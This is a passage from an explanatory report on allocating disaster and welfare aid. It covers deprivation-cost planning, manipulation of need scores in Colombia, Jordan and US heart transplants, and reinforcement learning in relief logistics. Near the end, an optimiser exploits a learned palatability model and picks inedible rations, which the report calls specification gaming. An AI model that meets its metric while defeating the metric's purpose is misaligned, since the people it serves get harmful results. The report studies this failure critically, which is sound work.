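Modellers have good reason to cap the price of a long wait, since the uncapped curve reaches trillions of dollars per person. But a cap can remove the incentive to help people who have reached it, because a delivery to them can only make the score worse. If no truck comes, the formula counts the capped price once, at the end of the plan. If a truck comes, the formula counts that price at the delivery, adds the cost of the trip and starts pricing a new wait.

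A low cap can lead the planner to abandon people even earlier. In the example with two villages of 100 people and two truckloads, splitting the loads between the villages cost far less than sending both to one. If the modeller caps the price at its 48-hour value of $1,418, splitting the loads costs about $157,000 and sending both to one village costs $149,000, so the planner leaves the other village without water for all 72 hours.

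Changing the unit of time can flatten a curve that has no cap. Chang and colleagues reused the numbers in the high-priority curve but counted time in periods instead of hours, and multiplied the result by 30. Five periods without supplies then cost $111, about 6.4 times as much as one. If a period is a day, which would fit the length of response they discuss, five days cost more than 100,000 times as much as one on the original hourly curve. The flatter curve puts much less weight on preventing the longest waits.

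A modeller could repair the cap by letting the price keep rising after the survival limit at the rate it had reached there. On the high-priority curve, that is about $965,000 per person for each further hour. The planner would then never treat a silent village as finished. But it might keep sending trucks to a place where everyone has died or left, so the agency should also check by phone, drone or helicopter, just as rescuers examine a patient before classing them as expectant.

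### When supplies stay in the warehouse

In the five-point experiment with the low-priority good and full truckloads, the planner sent out 49,000 units whether the warehouse held 60,000, 90,000 or 120,000. With 60,000 units, 18.3% of the stock was left at the end. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras acknowledge that rationing may be controversial when supplies are available, but defend it for the high-priority good because it prevents worse suffering later. This defence doesn't apply to low-priority goods still in the warehouse when the plan ended.

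The score also gives leftover stock no value, so the planner can't distinguish a useful reserve from food that will rot.

Van Steenbergen and colleagues got a similar result with three districts, even though supplies matched demand on average. They compared a simple rule to a plan calculated with perfect knowledge of future supply and demand. The rule sends drones to districts that have waited two periods, then trucks all remaining stock to the district with the highest deprivation cost.

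| Measure | Best plan with perfect information | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deprivation cost | $2,730 | $2,757 |
| Transport cost | $4,795 | $8,065 |
| Share of demand covered | 79% | 96% |
| Longest wait | 22 h | 15 h |

The two plans score almost the same on the suffering formula, but many aid workers would probably prefer the second if they could afford the transport. But high coverage does not guarantee a good plan. In the Nepal case without drones, the same rule covered 98% of demand but made some people wait 84 hours, because it served only one district every six hours.

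Giving suffering a low weight can stop deliveries altogether. When Chang and colleagues reduced the weight on deprivation cost to half or a quarter of its usual value, the best plan they found with all stock levels fixed in advance delivered nothing. At half the usual weight, that plan cost $141,274, while replanning every period cost $70,065, so delivering nothing was a poor choice even by the model's own measure.

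The simpler 2016 model requires at least one delivery to every point, but mainly because its formula would otherwise divide by zero. When a point gets only one delivery, Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras suggest solving the problem again without that point and using the new plan if its total cost, including the suffering at that point, is lower.

#### Forcing the planner to use its stock

Forbidding leftover stock while anyone is going without could send the extra supplies to the people who already wait least. In the low-priority experiment with 60,000 units, the planner would have to send 11 more full truckloads. If it still minimised social cost, nine would go to the nearest point and two to the second nearest. The agency would spend $1,300 to relieve about $1,050 worth of suffering, and people at the farthest point would still wait 21 hours at a time.

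The rule would also leave nothing in reserve for an aftershock. *CoRe-MARL* (Chowdhury, Prapti and colleagues, 2026) treats reserves more realistically. Its relief centres can use supplies locally, hold them or send them to another centre, and the model tracks the age of the stock and discards it when it expires. The objective rewards service at the worst-served centre, so supplies that expire there unused add nothing to the score. But it measures the share of demand met in each period rather than how long people have already waited.

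### When the plan ends too soon

A planner has little reason to prevent suffering that occurs after its plan ends. Suppose a village of 100 people runs out of the high-priority good six hours before the plan ends. Under the formula, those hours cost $473, so the planner skips a $500 trip. If the next delivery comes 48 hours after the village ran out, the suffering will cost $141,800.

Commercial planners have the same problem. *The Distributionally Robust Cyclic Inventory Routing Problem* (Jia, Schrotenboer and colleagues, 2026) explains that programs often delay deliveries near the end of a plan to save money, which leaves stocks unrealistically low and can interrupt service. Something similar may have happened in van Steenbergen and colleagues' Nepal case, where truck deliveries declined near the end. The researchers attribute this to limited remaining demand. But they had assumed a stable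 demand pattern, so deliveries probably declined because the plan was ending, not because people's needs had changed.

Moreno and colleagues' remedy applies the highest penalty on the curve to any need still unmet at the end of the plan, which can create a new problem. Suppose a village runs out of supplies at the start of a 72-hour plan and can get only one delivery, enough for ten hours. Under the ordinary high-priority curve, the best time for that delivery is the middle of the plan.

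| Delivery | Waits | Ordinary cost per person | Cost per person with the end penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 31 hours | 31 h and 31 h | $361 | $25,500 |
| After 62 hours | 62 h | $7,600 | $7,600 |

With the penalty, the planner makes people wait twice as long so that they will have supplies when the plan ends. A smaller penalty, based on when the next delivery is likely to come, would work better, but someone would have to estimate that time.

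Agencies can also replan regularly and carry out only the first part of each new plan. When Chang and colleagues did this, average deprivation cost fell from $93,642 to $21,265, and total cost fell by 12%. But all their plans ended at the same final period, so replanning could not remove the incentive to let stocks run down just before that period.

To avoid a fixed end, the agency can look the same distance ahead every time it replans. *Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2021) found that the gains from looking further ahead levelled off after a certain number of stages. Longer plans are also harder to solve. With 15 periods, Chang and colleagues reached their 15-minute limit in each of the first seven rounds, and the first plan could have been more than 40% worse than the best possible plan.

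Jia and colleagues instead use a repeating schedule, in which the end of each cycle joins the start of the next. This removes the incentive to run down stocks and suits the deliveries they studied, which were for a car maker. It could also suit a refugee camp with steady needs. But in the first days after an earthquake, roads, supplies and populations may change too much for any schedule to repeat.

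### People hidden by a village average

A village can appear well supplied while some of its people get nothing. Suppose water for 90 people reaches a village of 100 every day for three days. Coverage is 90%, but the deprivation cost depends on which people go without each day.

| Assumption about who goes without | Deprivation cost over three days |
|---|---|
| Nobody, because the village counts as supplied | $0 |
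| Ten different people each day | $2,300 |
| The same ten people every day | $253,300 |
| Everyone, because the deliveries were incomplete | $2,533,200 |

The full 2016 model makes the last assumption. The rule that van Steenbergen and colleagues use amounts to the third, because it counts the suffering of ten people while the district's recorded waiting time keeps rising. This is right if the same ten people keep missing out because they are too frail to queue. If families take turns, it greatly exaggerates the harm, and the planner may favour this village over one where people really have waited three days.

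Chang and colleagues try to infer separate groups from changes in demand. If unmet demand is 120, 100 and 120 units in three successive periods, they treat 100 units as missing throughout and the extra 20 in the first and third periods as separate one-period shortages. This is more precise than assuming everyone waits equally long, but the totals don't show whether the same people were short both times.

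The score also leaves out the cost of walking to the distribution point. In the New Orleans test with the scarcest supplies, social cost was $2.38 million with 10 distribution points and $2.65 million with 50. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras warn that these figures are not comparable because of this omission. An agency that chose the number of points by social cost anyway would pick 10. It would save on trucks, but people would have to walk further, and some might be unable to make the trip.

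The best remedy would be to track the time without supplies separately for each group that might miss out, such as people who can't walk to the distribution point. But every extra group makes the model larger and harder to solve. The agency would also have to find out who received supplies, often by asking people who have a reason to say they got nothing.

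## How do people and institutions manipulate measures of need?

Once a measure of need decides who gets aid, people can gain by changing it. A village can inflate its headcount or, under a deprivation cost objective, exaggerate how long it has been without water. Suppose the two villages on the valley road run out just as the truck leaves, but the small one claims to have run out ten hours earlier. The planner sends the truck there first, and the true deprivation cost rises from $1,370 to $1,805. Such claims have a large effect when the curve is steep. On the high-priority curve, every 19 hours of invented waiting count as much as a tenfold increase in population. An agency can't easily find out when a village's water ran out, whereas it can recount the residents later.

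The incentive to manipulate a score is strongest near a threshold. If only families with a score of 47 or less get health insurance, a family at 48 can get it by lowering its score one point, while a family at 30 gains nothing from a lower score. The severity classes in UN appeals create a similar step between class 3 and class 4.

Officials and institutions, as well as families, can gain from manipulating measures of need. Mayors may want votes, hospitals may want organs for their patients, and armies may want food. Some report false information, while others change the facts themselves, pressure the people who assess need, or take the aid after it arrives.

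### Colombia's poverty score

In 1994, Colombia began interviewing households for a Census of the Poor. A computer program converted each family's answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100 (least poor), and urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but municipal officials ran the interviews and processed the answers. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003.

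At first, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews jumped before mayoral elections. Sometime after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal officials. From 1998, far more people had scores just below the threshold than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years.

Camacho and Conover tested whether something other than manipulation could explain the jump at 47. They calculated how many combinations of answers could produce each score and found no jump there. They also applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which did not affect anyone's benefits, and again found no jump. Colombia's 1999 recession would have lowered scores generally rather than concentrating them on one side of 47.

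When the researchers recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the original scores, so somebody had changed the answers rather than the final scores. About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month, and 97% of them fell below the threshold, compared with half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but their records all showed the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and a score of 31.

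These patterns suggest manipulation by officials more than by families, although there were also stories of people hiding their belongings or borrowing children. The gap at the threshold was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in the six months before the next election.

The researchers roughly estimate that about three million people had their scores lowered, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. This cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. The harm depends on who those people were. In 1993, people with a score of exactly 47 lived on about $49 a month each, compared with $36 for those with scores up to 25, so some of those who gained were probably poor too. But if mayors chose them for their votes, the money went to political supporters ahead of people in greater need.

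Households can produce the same pattern without help from officials. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found a large cluster of scores at a benefit threshold in Georgia's national welfare programme, which they attribute to manipulation by households.

### Heart patients and the devices that raise their priority

Sometimes the report is true, but people have changed their behaviour to get a better score. Since October 2018, the United States has ranked adults waiting for a heart transplant by six levels of urgency, with status 1 the most urgent. A patient's level depends partly on their treatment, which their doctors choose.

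Before the change, stable patients with a durable heart pump, which is implanted for long-term use, had the second-highest priority. They now start at status 4. According to *Complications and Status Upgrades among Adult Heart Transplant Candidates with Durable LVADs*, doctors have since implanted far fewer of these pumps, and listings of patients with temporary devices, which can bring a higher status, have risen significantly.

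*Impact of the new heart allocation policy* studied patients with certain less common heart conditions. Most joined the waiting list at status 4, but patients tended to be at the more urgent status 2 when they received a heart, apparently because doctors had given them balloon pumps. Critics had warned that the new criteria relied heavily on treatments that don't generally benefit such patients. If doctors choose a device because it raises a patient's status, the patient takes on its medical risks to move up the list.

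The change in treatment doesn't prove that doctors are gaming the rules, because a registry that records only the device can't show why a doctor chose it. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* found that fewer urgent patients died or deteriorated on the waiting list after 2018, and that three-year survival after a transplant stayed about the same. The study left out patients on the most intensive form of life support. Its results suggest that the rules may be selecting sicker patients, as intended, and that better devices may be keeping more of them alive.

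Hospitals can also request an exception if they believe a patient's case is more urgent than the standard criteria indicate. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* explains that the 2018 reform was partly intended to reduce reliance on these requests. But the share of listings with an exception has risen to about 30–40%, according to earlier research cited in *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025). Patients with exceptions are less likely to die on the waiting list than patients who meet the standard criteria for the same status.

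A patient waiting for a heart transplant gets a higher status as soon as the hospital requests an exception, and a regional board reviews the request afterwards. Ahn and colleagues studied 8,269 patients whose hospitals requested exceptions between 2018 and 2023. The boards approved 97% of the requests. The paperwork typically took three days to reach the board, and a quarter of the patients received a heart before it arrived.

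The boards later denied the requests of 115 patients who had already received hearts. Of the 67 transplanted at status 2, 32 should have been at status 4 and 19 at status 6, the lowest. The 115 patients had passed 7,381 others on the lists for those hearts, of whom 117 died or became too ill for a transplant within six weeks. A stricter rule would not have saved most of those 117, since there were only 115 hearts and thousands of people had been passed over for them.

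### Pressure on famine assessors

Governments sometimes want a measure of need to be lower. A finding of famine may bring aid but also blame, especially if the government is fighting a war in the area.

Most famine findings come from the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a system run by UN agencies, aid organisations and governments. It sorts areas into five phases of hunger, and phase 5 is catastrophe or famine. In 2021, Ethiopia's government refused to endorse an IPC estimate that about 350,000 people in and around Tigray faced catastrophic hunger. In December 2024, Sudan's government suspended its participation in the IPC shortly before the system reported that famine had spread to five areas.

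Disputes about the figures are harder to judge. In December 2024, the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network warned of famine in northern Gaza. The US ambassador to Israel publicly attacked the warning for using an outdated population figure, and the network withdrew it. Far fewer people may have remained in the area by then, so the correction could have been justified even if the pressure was not. But a smaller population would not by itself mean that those who remained had enough to eat.

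In August 2025, the IPC confirmed famine in Gaza Governorate. Israel accused the IPC of lowering the threshold for child malnutrition from 30% to 15%. The IPC's manual already included both thresholds, which apply to different measurements. The 30% threshold applies when assessors compare children's weight with their height, and the 15% threshold applies when they measure the circumference of children's upper arms, which is easier to do in a war.

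Honest assessors can reach different conclusions too, because indicators of hunger often give conflicting results. In Food Security Portal's *Right‑Sizing Food Assistance*, Rice and Vos compared five common indicators and found generally very low correlations between them. In areas at phase 4, the second most severe, 41% of people had no shortfall on a standard food consumption score. In phase 1 areas, which supposedly have no serious hunger, a third of people had a shortfall. The estimated yearly cost of closing Afghanistan's food gap ranged from $311 million to $653 million, depending on the indicator.

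These differences can arise without anyone cheating, but they make cheating harder to detect, because a government or agency can choose the indicator that suits it and defend the choice on technical grounds. Assessors can make such selective choices more difficult by deciding, before they collect data, which indicators to use and how to handle conflicting results.

### Food that never reached the people on the list

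In Ethiopia, the main problem in 2023 came after delivery. Investigators found that food meant for hungry people was going to soldiers and traders. The US aid agency USAID and the World Food Programme stopped food aid to Tigray that spring and to the whole country in June. USAID described the diversion as widespread and coordinated, and a briefing for donors said federal and regional authorities appeared to be behind it. Ethiopia's government denied being primarily responsible.

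The suspension also cut off food to people who had no part in the theft. About 20 million Ethiopians needed food aid at the time, and local officials in Tigray linked hundreds of deaths from hunger to the halt. USAID resumed nationwide deliveries in December 2023 for a one-year trial. Under the new arrangements, aid organisations rather than government officials chose who received food, and they gained more control over storage and distribution.

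A deprivation cost planner would be particularly vulnerable to this kind of theft, because a delivery resets a village's waiting time even if soldiers take the food an hour later. The planner would then send the next truck elsewhere, and the village would lose its place in the queue as well as its food. To prevent this, the agency has to ask recipients what they received and enter that amount instead of the amount the truck unloaded.

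### Manipulation or error in Jordan?

Jordan's Takaful programme pays poor families between 40 and 136 dinars a month ($56 to $192). The National Aid Fund, which runs it, first checks basic eligibility, then uses a formula with 57 indicators to rank families by poverty. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) drew on 70 interviews, 36 of them with applicants. It documents how the formula can go wrong, but a sample like this can't establish how often it does.

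Some applicants manipulated the data. The formula counts a car against a family, and a car less than five years old disqualifies the family. In the village of Burbaita, a community activist told Human Rights Watch that he had six or seven cars registered in his name so that their real owners could qualify. The owners said they needed the cars to fetch water and food. These false records may have made the ranking more accurate, since an old car used to carry water is poor evidence of wealth.

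Other problems arose without any manipulation. One man had sold his car, but an outdated record still listed it in his name, which may have counted against him. Even accurate data can make a family seem less poor than it is. The formula treats high electricity use as a sign of wealth, although poor families may use more because they have badly insulated homes or old appliances.

The formula deliberately counts only Jordanian citizens, and Jordanian women generally can't pass their citizenship to children they have with a foreign husband. A Jordanian woman with a Syrian husband and three children may therefore count as living alone. Better data would not help her, because the program is applying the rule as written.

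#### How a rule against lying produced false answers

After an audit, the National Aid Fund found that many applicants reported no income but high living expenses. It suspected that some were hiding income, so it stopped accepting expenses more than about 20% above income. Several applicants said the online form wouldn't accept any expenses above income.

The rule assumes that people can't spend much more than they earn, but poor families often borrow or get help from relatives. Abdelhameed, who worked in a coffee shop in Amman, earned 250 dinars a month and had expenses of about 460. Even by the agency's account, he could report only about 300 dinars of expenses. He reduced his expenses on the form to match his income. To report them in full, he would have had to claim an income of at least 383 dinars, which could have hurt his chances because the programme uses reported income for the ranking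 whenever it is higher than the formula's estimate.

Ten applicants told Human Rights Watch that they had changed their figures to get past this check. It was meant to catch people who exaggerated their need, but it led some honest applicants to understate theirs.

#### The World Bank's reply

The World Bank, which helped finance the programme, told Human Rights Watch that it was among the most cost-effective ways of reducing poverty in Jordan. According to an undated World Bank fact sheet, scores are calculated automatically, without human decisions, and applicants can see their score and why they were rejected, and can have wrong data corrected. The government has revised the formula several times. *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (World Bank, 2024) estimates that cash transfers reached 62% of the poor in 2021 and reduced the poverty rate by 1.4 percentage points.

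These figures are a serious argument for the programme, but they don't resolve the complaint about individual errors, because a formula can reduce poverty overall and still misjudge a particular family. Automatic calculation doesn't prevent manipulation either. Colombia's scores also came from a computer program, and the false information was in the answers it used. Jordan is better protected because about 80% of the information on each form comes from government records, but applicants then depend on those records being correct.

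Some of the anger in Jordan was about scarcity. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, so at least 280,000 would have been rejected even if the ranking had been perfect. A rejected family can't tell whether the formula misjudged it or others were poorer. Applicants usually learn only that they are "not among the poorest", and one woman who appealed told Human Rights Watch she got no explanation.

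Jordan is still investing in such systems. According to Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program*, the government expected to launch a new social registry by June 2026, about six months late. More complete records could correct the mistake about the sold car, but they would not make electricity use a better measure of poverty.

### What secrecy and checking cost

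Agencies often respond to manipulation by hiding the formula. Colombia did this in 2003, when it began a second Census of the Poor with new questions. It also restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Secrecy makes it harder for an official to work out which answers will put a family just under the eligibility cutoff. But Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia and colleagues that still found manipulation by individuals in the second census. People don't need to know the exact weights to guess that reporting a car or a large television will make them less likely to qualify.

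This secrecy harms honest applicants because they can't check whether the agency treated them correctly. Jordan's National Aid Fund refused to give Human Rights Watch the full list of indicators and their weights, saying that they were for internal use and changed constantly. An applicant may be able to correct a wrong entry about a car, but can't judge how much it mattered or argue that the formula gives cars too much weight. Secrecy can also favour people with connections, if officials who know the formula share it with them.

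Audits let an agency publish its formula and still catch false claims. If it checks one village in ten, a village that cares only about expected gains will be deterred if the penalty for a false claim is more than nine times what it would gain by getting away with it. But the agency can hardly withhold water as a penalty, because families would suffer for a lie their mayor may have told. Penalizing the officials responsible would be fairer, but aid agencies rarely have the power to do so.

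The timing of a check also matters, because a transplanted heart, unlike money, can't be taken back. Ahn and colleagues want boards to review exception requests before patients move up the list. When the United States introduced such a national board for livers in 2019, approval rates fell with no effect on deaths among waiting patients. But if patients must wait for a review, a slow board puts urgent cases at risk. Of all heart patients with exception requests, 1.1% died or became too ill for a transplant before the board received their application, even though they already had the higher status.

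In disaster relief, taking three days to check a village's claim of need could do more harm than accepting a false one. An agency could send the first delivery without checking the claim, then check it before sending the next. This would limit what a village could gain by lying without delaying the first delivery to an honest one.

### Choosing indicators that are harder to change

A formula can also give less weight to facts that people can easily change or hide. Even asking about an asset can change whether people later report owning it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an Indonesian experiment in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey.

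Björkegren and colleagues ran a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to measure how easily people can change their behaviour. Their app recorded calls, messages and other phone use, much like the apps that Kenyan lenders use to decide who gets a loan. In some weeks, the researchers paid participants to change a randomly chosen behaviour, for example by offering 3 shillings for each text message sent.

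People changed some behaviours much more than others. For each US cent of reward per action, they sent about 24 more texts a week but called only about 0.5 more people during working hours. They could increase outgoing calls and messages more easily than incoming ones. They could also change simple averages more easily than complex measures, such as how much the length of their calls varied.

Participants also differed in gaming ability. Those at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times easier to change their behaviour than those at the 10th. A formula based on easily changed behaviour therefore partly rewards skill at gaming, which has little to do with need.

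Björkegren and colleagues cite research by Niehaus and others showing that extra poverty indicators can make targeting worse when officials are corrupt, because they make it harder to verify who is eligible. An indicator that is hard to fake can also be hard for an honest person to change. A poor family in a badly insulated flat, for example, can't easily cut its electricity use to look as poor as it is.

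### Scoring rules that expect gaming

A planner can still use indicators that people can change if it predicts how much they will change them and chooses the weights accordingly. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) develops and tests such a method.

Suppose an agency pays each person α + βx dollars, where x is an indicator of need and β is its weight. Changing the indicator by s units costs the person ½cs² in effort or money, so small changes are cheap and large ones expensive. Each extra unit brings β dollars, and the person does best by raising the indicator by β/c units. The researchers' rule chooses the weights that

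minimise the average of (y − α − β(x + β/c))²,

where y is the amount that the person should receive and x is now the indicator's value without gaming. A standard method leaves out the β/c because it assumes that people won't react to the rule.

If β is $10 and c is 5, people raise the indicator by two units and collect an extra $20. If everyone did this, the agency could stay within its budget by lowering α by $20. But if half the applicants can't or won't game the rule, the agency has to lower α by $10, so those applicants lose $10 each and the others gain $10.

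Halving the weight to $5 reduces the change to one unit and the extra payment to $5, a quarter of what it was. But it also makes the formula less sensitive to real differences, so somebody whose true need is four units greater gets only $20 more instead of $40. The method is designed to find the best compromise between these two errors, and it moves weight towards indicators that are harder to change.

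In the last stage of the Kenyan experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as a particular type of person, such as a high earner. Some participants learned how the rule worked. The new rules classified people more accurately on average than standard ones. Publishing a standard rule made its predictions 23% worse, while publishing one of the new rules made them only 9.3% worse. An agency that used one of the new rules could therefore explain its formula to applicants and lose much less accuracy than it would with a standard rule.

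To use the method, an agency must find out how hard each indicator is to change and how that difficulty varies. The researchers did this by paying people to game the app for weeks. An agency could do the same before a slow-moving cash transfer programme, but not after an earthquake. If it misjudges the difficulty, the rule may perform worse than an ordinary one. The experiment also rewarded people for looking rich, whereas aid applicants have reason to look poor, and making fewer calls may be easier than making more.

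According to the 2025 version, the experiment was the first, to the researchers' knowledge, to test such a rule on real decisions. Its results on gaming are encouraging, but it gives little support for using phone data to find the poor. In the 2020 analysis, a standard model with 12 measures of phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in participants' incomes, even before anyone had a reason to game it.

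## What happens when learning algorithms and language models pursue these objectives?

Most of the planners described so far solve each new problem from scratch. A reinforcement learning program learns beforehand, usually in a simulation. It makes a decision, receives a reward or penalty, and gradually changes its behaviour to improve its total over the whole run. It can train on thousands of simulated disasters and make its worst mistakes there, without harming anyone.

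### Turning social cost into a reward

To train such a program for relief work, a modeller can use social cost as the penalty. The program then does better when it spends less on transport and leaves people waiting for less time. Van Steenbergen and colleagues took this approach. Every six hours, their program looks at the stock in the central warehouse and at each district's stock, shortage, waiting time and expected demand. It then chooses the shipments x that minimise

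C(S, x) + V(S′).

S is the present situation, and C is the transport and deprivation cost of the current period. S′ is the situation after the shipments arrive, and V is a learned estimate of all the costs that follow from S′.

Without V, the planner would often act too late. Suppose 100 people have just run out of a low-priority good, a trip costs $200, and one delivery would last until the end of the plan. On the researchers' curve, e^(0.065t) − 1, the next six hours of waiting would cost only $48, so a planner that ignored V would keep the truck at the depot. It would do the same three more times and send the truck after 24 hours, when another six hours would cost $227. By then, the wait would have cost $376, all avoidable with an immediate trip.

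The program learns V from simulated runs by comparing its estimates with the costs that followed each situation and moving the estimates towards those costs. It also makes some random choices during training, because otherwise it might never try a good plan that it had rated poorly.

The researchers built two versions. One uses a linear formula for each district and period, based on the district's stock, its waiting time and the deprivation cost expected next. The other uses a single neural network for all the districts. The linear version is easier to explain because anyone can see how much weight it gives each factor. In both versions, a solver chooses the shipments, with V as part of its objective, so the planner can't send goods that the warehouse doesn't have.

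Earlier programs stored a separate value for each action in each situation, as Yu and colleagues did in 2021 with a method called Q-learning. According to van Steenbergen and colleagues, this method found the best plans for up to eight places and 12 periods, up to six times faster than an exact method. But demand in those problems was known in advance, and the tables grow very quickly as problems get larger. If each of eight places could have waited between 0 and 12 periods, there would be more than 800 million combinations of waiting times, although many would never occur. Learned formulas avoid such tables by estimating the value of situations that did not occur in training.

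### Trucks and drones in a simulated Nepal

Van Steenbergen and colleagues tested their planners on small invented problems and on a simulation based on the 2015 Nepal earthquake. A truck carried 5,000 units and a drone 200. The results for Nepal with both trucks and drones were as follows.

| Planner | Total cost | Deprivation cost | Longest wait | Demand covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, linear | $30,464 | $8,816 | 26 h | 91% |
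| Learned, neural network | $31,336 | $10,767 | 32 h | 90% |
| Re-optimisation | $33,130 | $9,439 | 25 h | 89% |
| Simple rule | $34,200 | $12,555 | 18 h | 97% |
| PPO | $44,303 | $10,016 | 24 h | 99% |

Re-optimisation solves the rest of the problem again every six hours, using expected supply and demand. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used learning algorithm, which here chose the shipments without a solver.

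The linear planner had the lowest total cost, 8% below re-optimisation. Once trained, it took about a hundredth of a second per decision in the invented problems with six districts, while re-optimisation could take up to the 15-minute limit.

But the longest wait was shorter under the simple rule than under any other planner, and the rule's plan cost only 12% more than the linear planner's. An agency mainly concerned about the longest wait might well prefer the simple rule. The learned planners were minimising a total rather than the longest wait, and the curve they used rises fairly slowly.

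Learning did not help when the agency had only trucks. Re-optimisation cost $37,172, and its longest wait was 32 hours. The linear planner cost 8% more, with a longest wait of 48 hours, and the neural network cost 36% more, with a longest wait of 42 hours. The researchers suggest that anticipating uncertainty matters less with trucks because a full truckload covers demand for several periods.

#### How much came from the drones?

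The researchers report that drones reduced combined transport and deprivation costs by 16–20% and the longest wait by 19–40%. These figures compare the best planner with drones to the best planner without them, so part of the saving comes from changing the planner. In Nepal, adding drones while keeping re-optimisation cut the combined cost by 11%, and switching to the linear planner cut it by a further 8%.

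The shorter waits came almost entirely from the drones. Adding drones to re-optimisation cut the longest wait from 32 hours to 25 in Nepal, and from 35 to 22 in a test with three districts. In each test, switching from re-optimisation with drones to the cheapest learned planner changed the longest wait by only an hour. Drones help because they can take a small load to a small district, which would otherwise wait until a truck trip was worthwhile.

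Even so, districts with many people and cheap transport received relatively more supplies and suffered less. Learning the future effects of a delivery doesn't remove remote places' disadvantage.

These results come from simulations, although the data on locations, roads and damage came from Nepal. The researchers assumed that 2% of the damaged houses would need supplies each day, and that aid workers would report every district's stock and waiting time every six hours. A planner trained on accurate reports might do much worse if some districts stopped reporting or exaggerated their needs.

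### A reward with no term for fairness

Reinforcement learning can also produce a plan that people like for reasons that are not in the formula. Jin (2025), in *Designing an efficient and equitable humanitarian supply chain dynamically via reinforcement learning*, used PPO to decide which collection centres and warehouses to open each day. The reward was

log((1 + value of aid delivered) / (1 + cost)).

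The formula values each delivered kit at 100, wherever it goes, and has no term for waiting time or inequality. Because it rewards a high ratio of value to cost, leaving people out can raise the reward. Suppose delivering 1,000 kits costs 5,000 for a nearby camp and 10,000 for a distant one. Supplying only the nearby camp delivers 20 times as much value as it costs. Supplying both delivers about 13 times as much, so it gets a lower reward.

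In Jin's simulations, the trained policy achieved a higher average satisfaction rate (the share of demand met at each place) than three other optimisation runs. It kept this rate high even when costs rose. Two of those runs, which used a genetic algorithm, earned a slightly higher total reward by spending less and meeting less of the demand.

Jin treats this as a strength and argues that the program learned to prioritize satisfaction. But the reward doesn't prioritize satisfaction, and the program scored lower than the cheaper plans. A simpler explanation is that training didn't find the highest-scoring policy. If so, an agency couldn't rely on the result, because better training might lead the program to choose the cheaper plans.

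The test also provides little evidence about fairness between places. The program opened and closed sites, while the simulation drew the quantities at random and reduced any that exceeded demand. The average satisfaction rate can also be high even if some places get nothing. When Jin left only 5 collection centres to supply 15 places, satisfaction stayed below about 75% and the reward did not improve with training. Opening the right sites can't make up for a severe shortage, which is when fair distribution matters most.

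### When the optimiser finds a model's mistakes

Some goals are hard to write as a formula. The World Food Programme's developers had to turn nutrition experts' unwritten rules into constraints to stop Optimus from proposing rations nobody would want to eat. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues, 2021) tried to learn such rules from data.

Researchers trained models to predict how palatable a daily ration would be, from 0 (inedible) to 1. An optimisation program then searched for the cheapest nutritious ration that a model rated at 0.5 or higher. One example ration, with 384 grams of wheat and some lentils and maize meal, had a palatability of 0.44. Another, which replaced most of the wheat with flour and added chickpeas and a little meat, scored 0.74.

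The scores came from a formula based on suggestions by World Food Programme experts, not from people who had eaten the food. Using a formula made the study less realistic, but it let the researchers check the true score of any ration the program chose. They reported mean squared errors, and the table gives their square roots, which are on the same scale as palatability.

| Model | Typical error on ordinary rations | On the optimiser's rations | On the optimiser's rations, with a trust region |
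|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Decision tree | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Random forest | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Boosted trees | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Neural network | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

The boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, were accurate on ordinary rations, but their typical error on the rations the optimiser chose was half the rating scale. A ration they rated as barely acceptable could therefore have been inedible.

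This happens because the optimiser looks for the cheapest ration the model accepts, rather than choosing at random. Suppose the model rejects 990 of 1,000 cheap, unpalatable rations and wrongly accepts the other ten. It is 99% accurate on these rations, but if those ten cost less than any palatable ration, the optimiser will always pick one of them. This is a case of specification gaming, because the program meets its constraint on predicted palatability while choosing an unpalatable ration, which defeats the constraint's purpose.

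Van Steenbergen and colleagues' solver could exploit errors in V in the same way, by choosing shipments whose later costs V underestimates. But training reveals the costs of those shipments, so their program can correct V, whereas the palatability model got no such feedback on the optimiser's choices.

#### Staying close to the data

A trust region limits the optimiser to decisions similar to those in the data. Maragno and colleagues used the convex hull as the trust region, which here is the set of all weighted averages of the rations in the dataset. If no ration in the dataset has more than 40 grams of oil, no weighted average does either, so the optimiser can't propose 200 grams.

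The trust region brought the errors close to their ordinary levels for most of the models but made the problem slower to solve. With boosted trees, the average solving time rose from half a second to a minute. An average of two good rations may also be bad if they come from very different diets, so the researchers grouped similar rations and allowed averages only within a group. Using 50 groups made the program 89% faster and raised the cost of the ration by less than 0.25%.

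A trust region can't correct flaws in the data. If a survey asked only camp leaders what they liked, the optimiser would stay close to the leaders' tastes. The trust region may also rule out a good ration because nobody has tried anything like it.

The researchers also trained 25 decision trees on different samples of the data. Requiring all 25 to accept a ration, instead of half, raised true palatability by 11.3% and cost by 2.5%.

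#### A statistical guarantee

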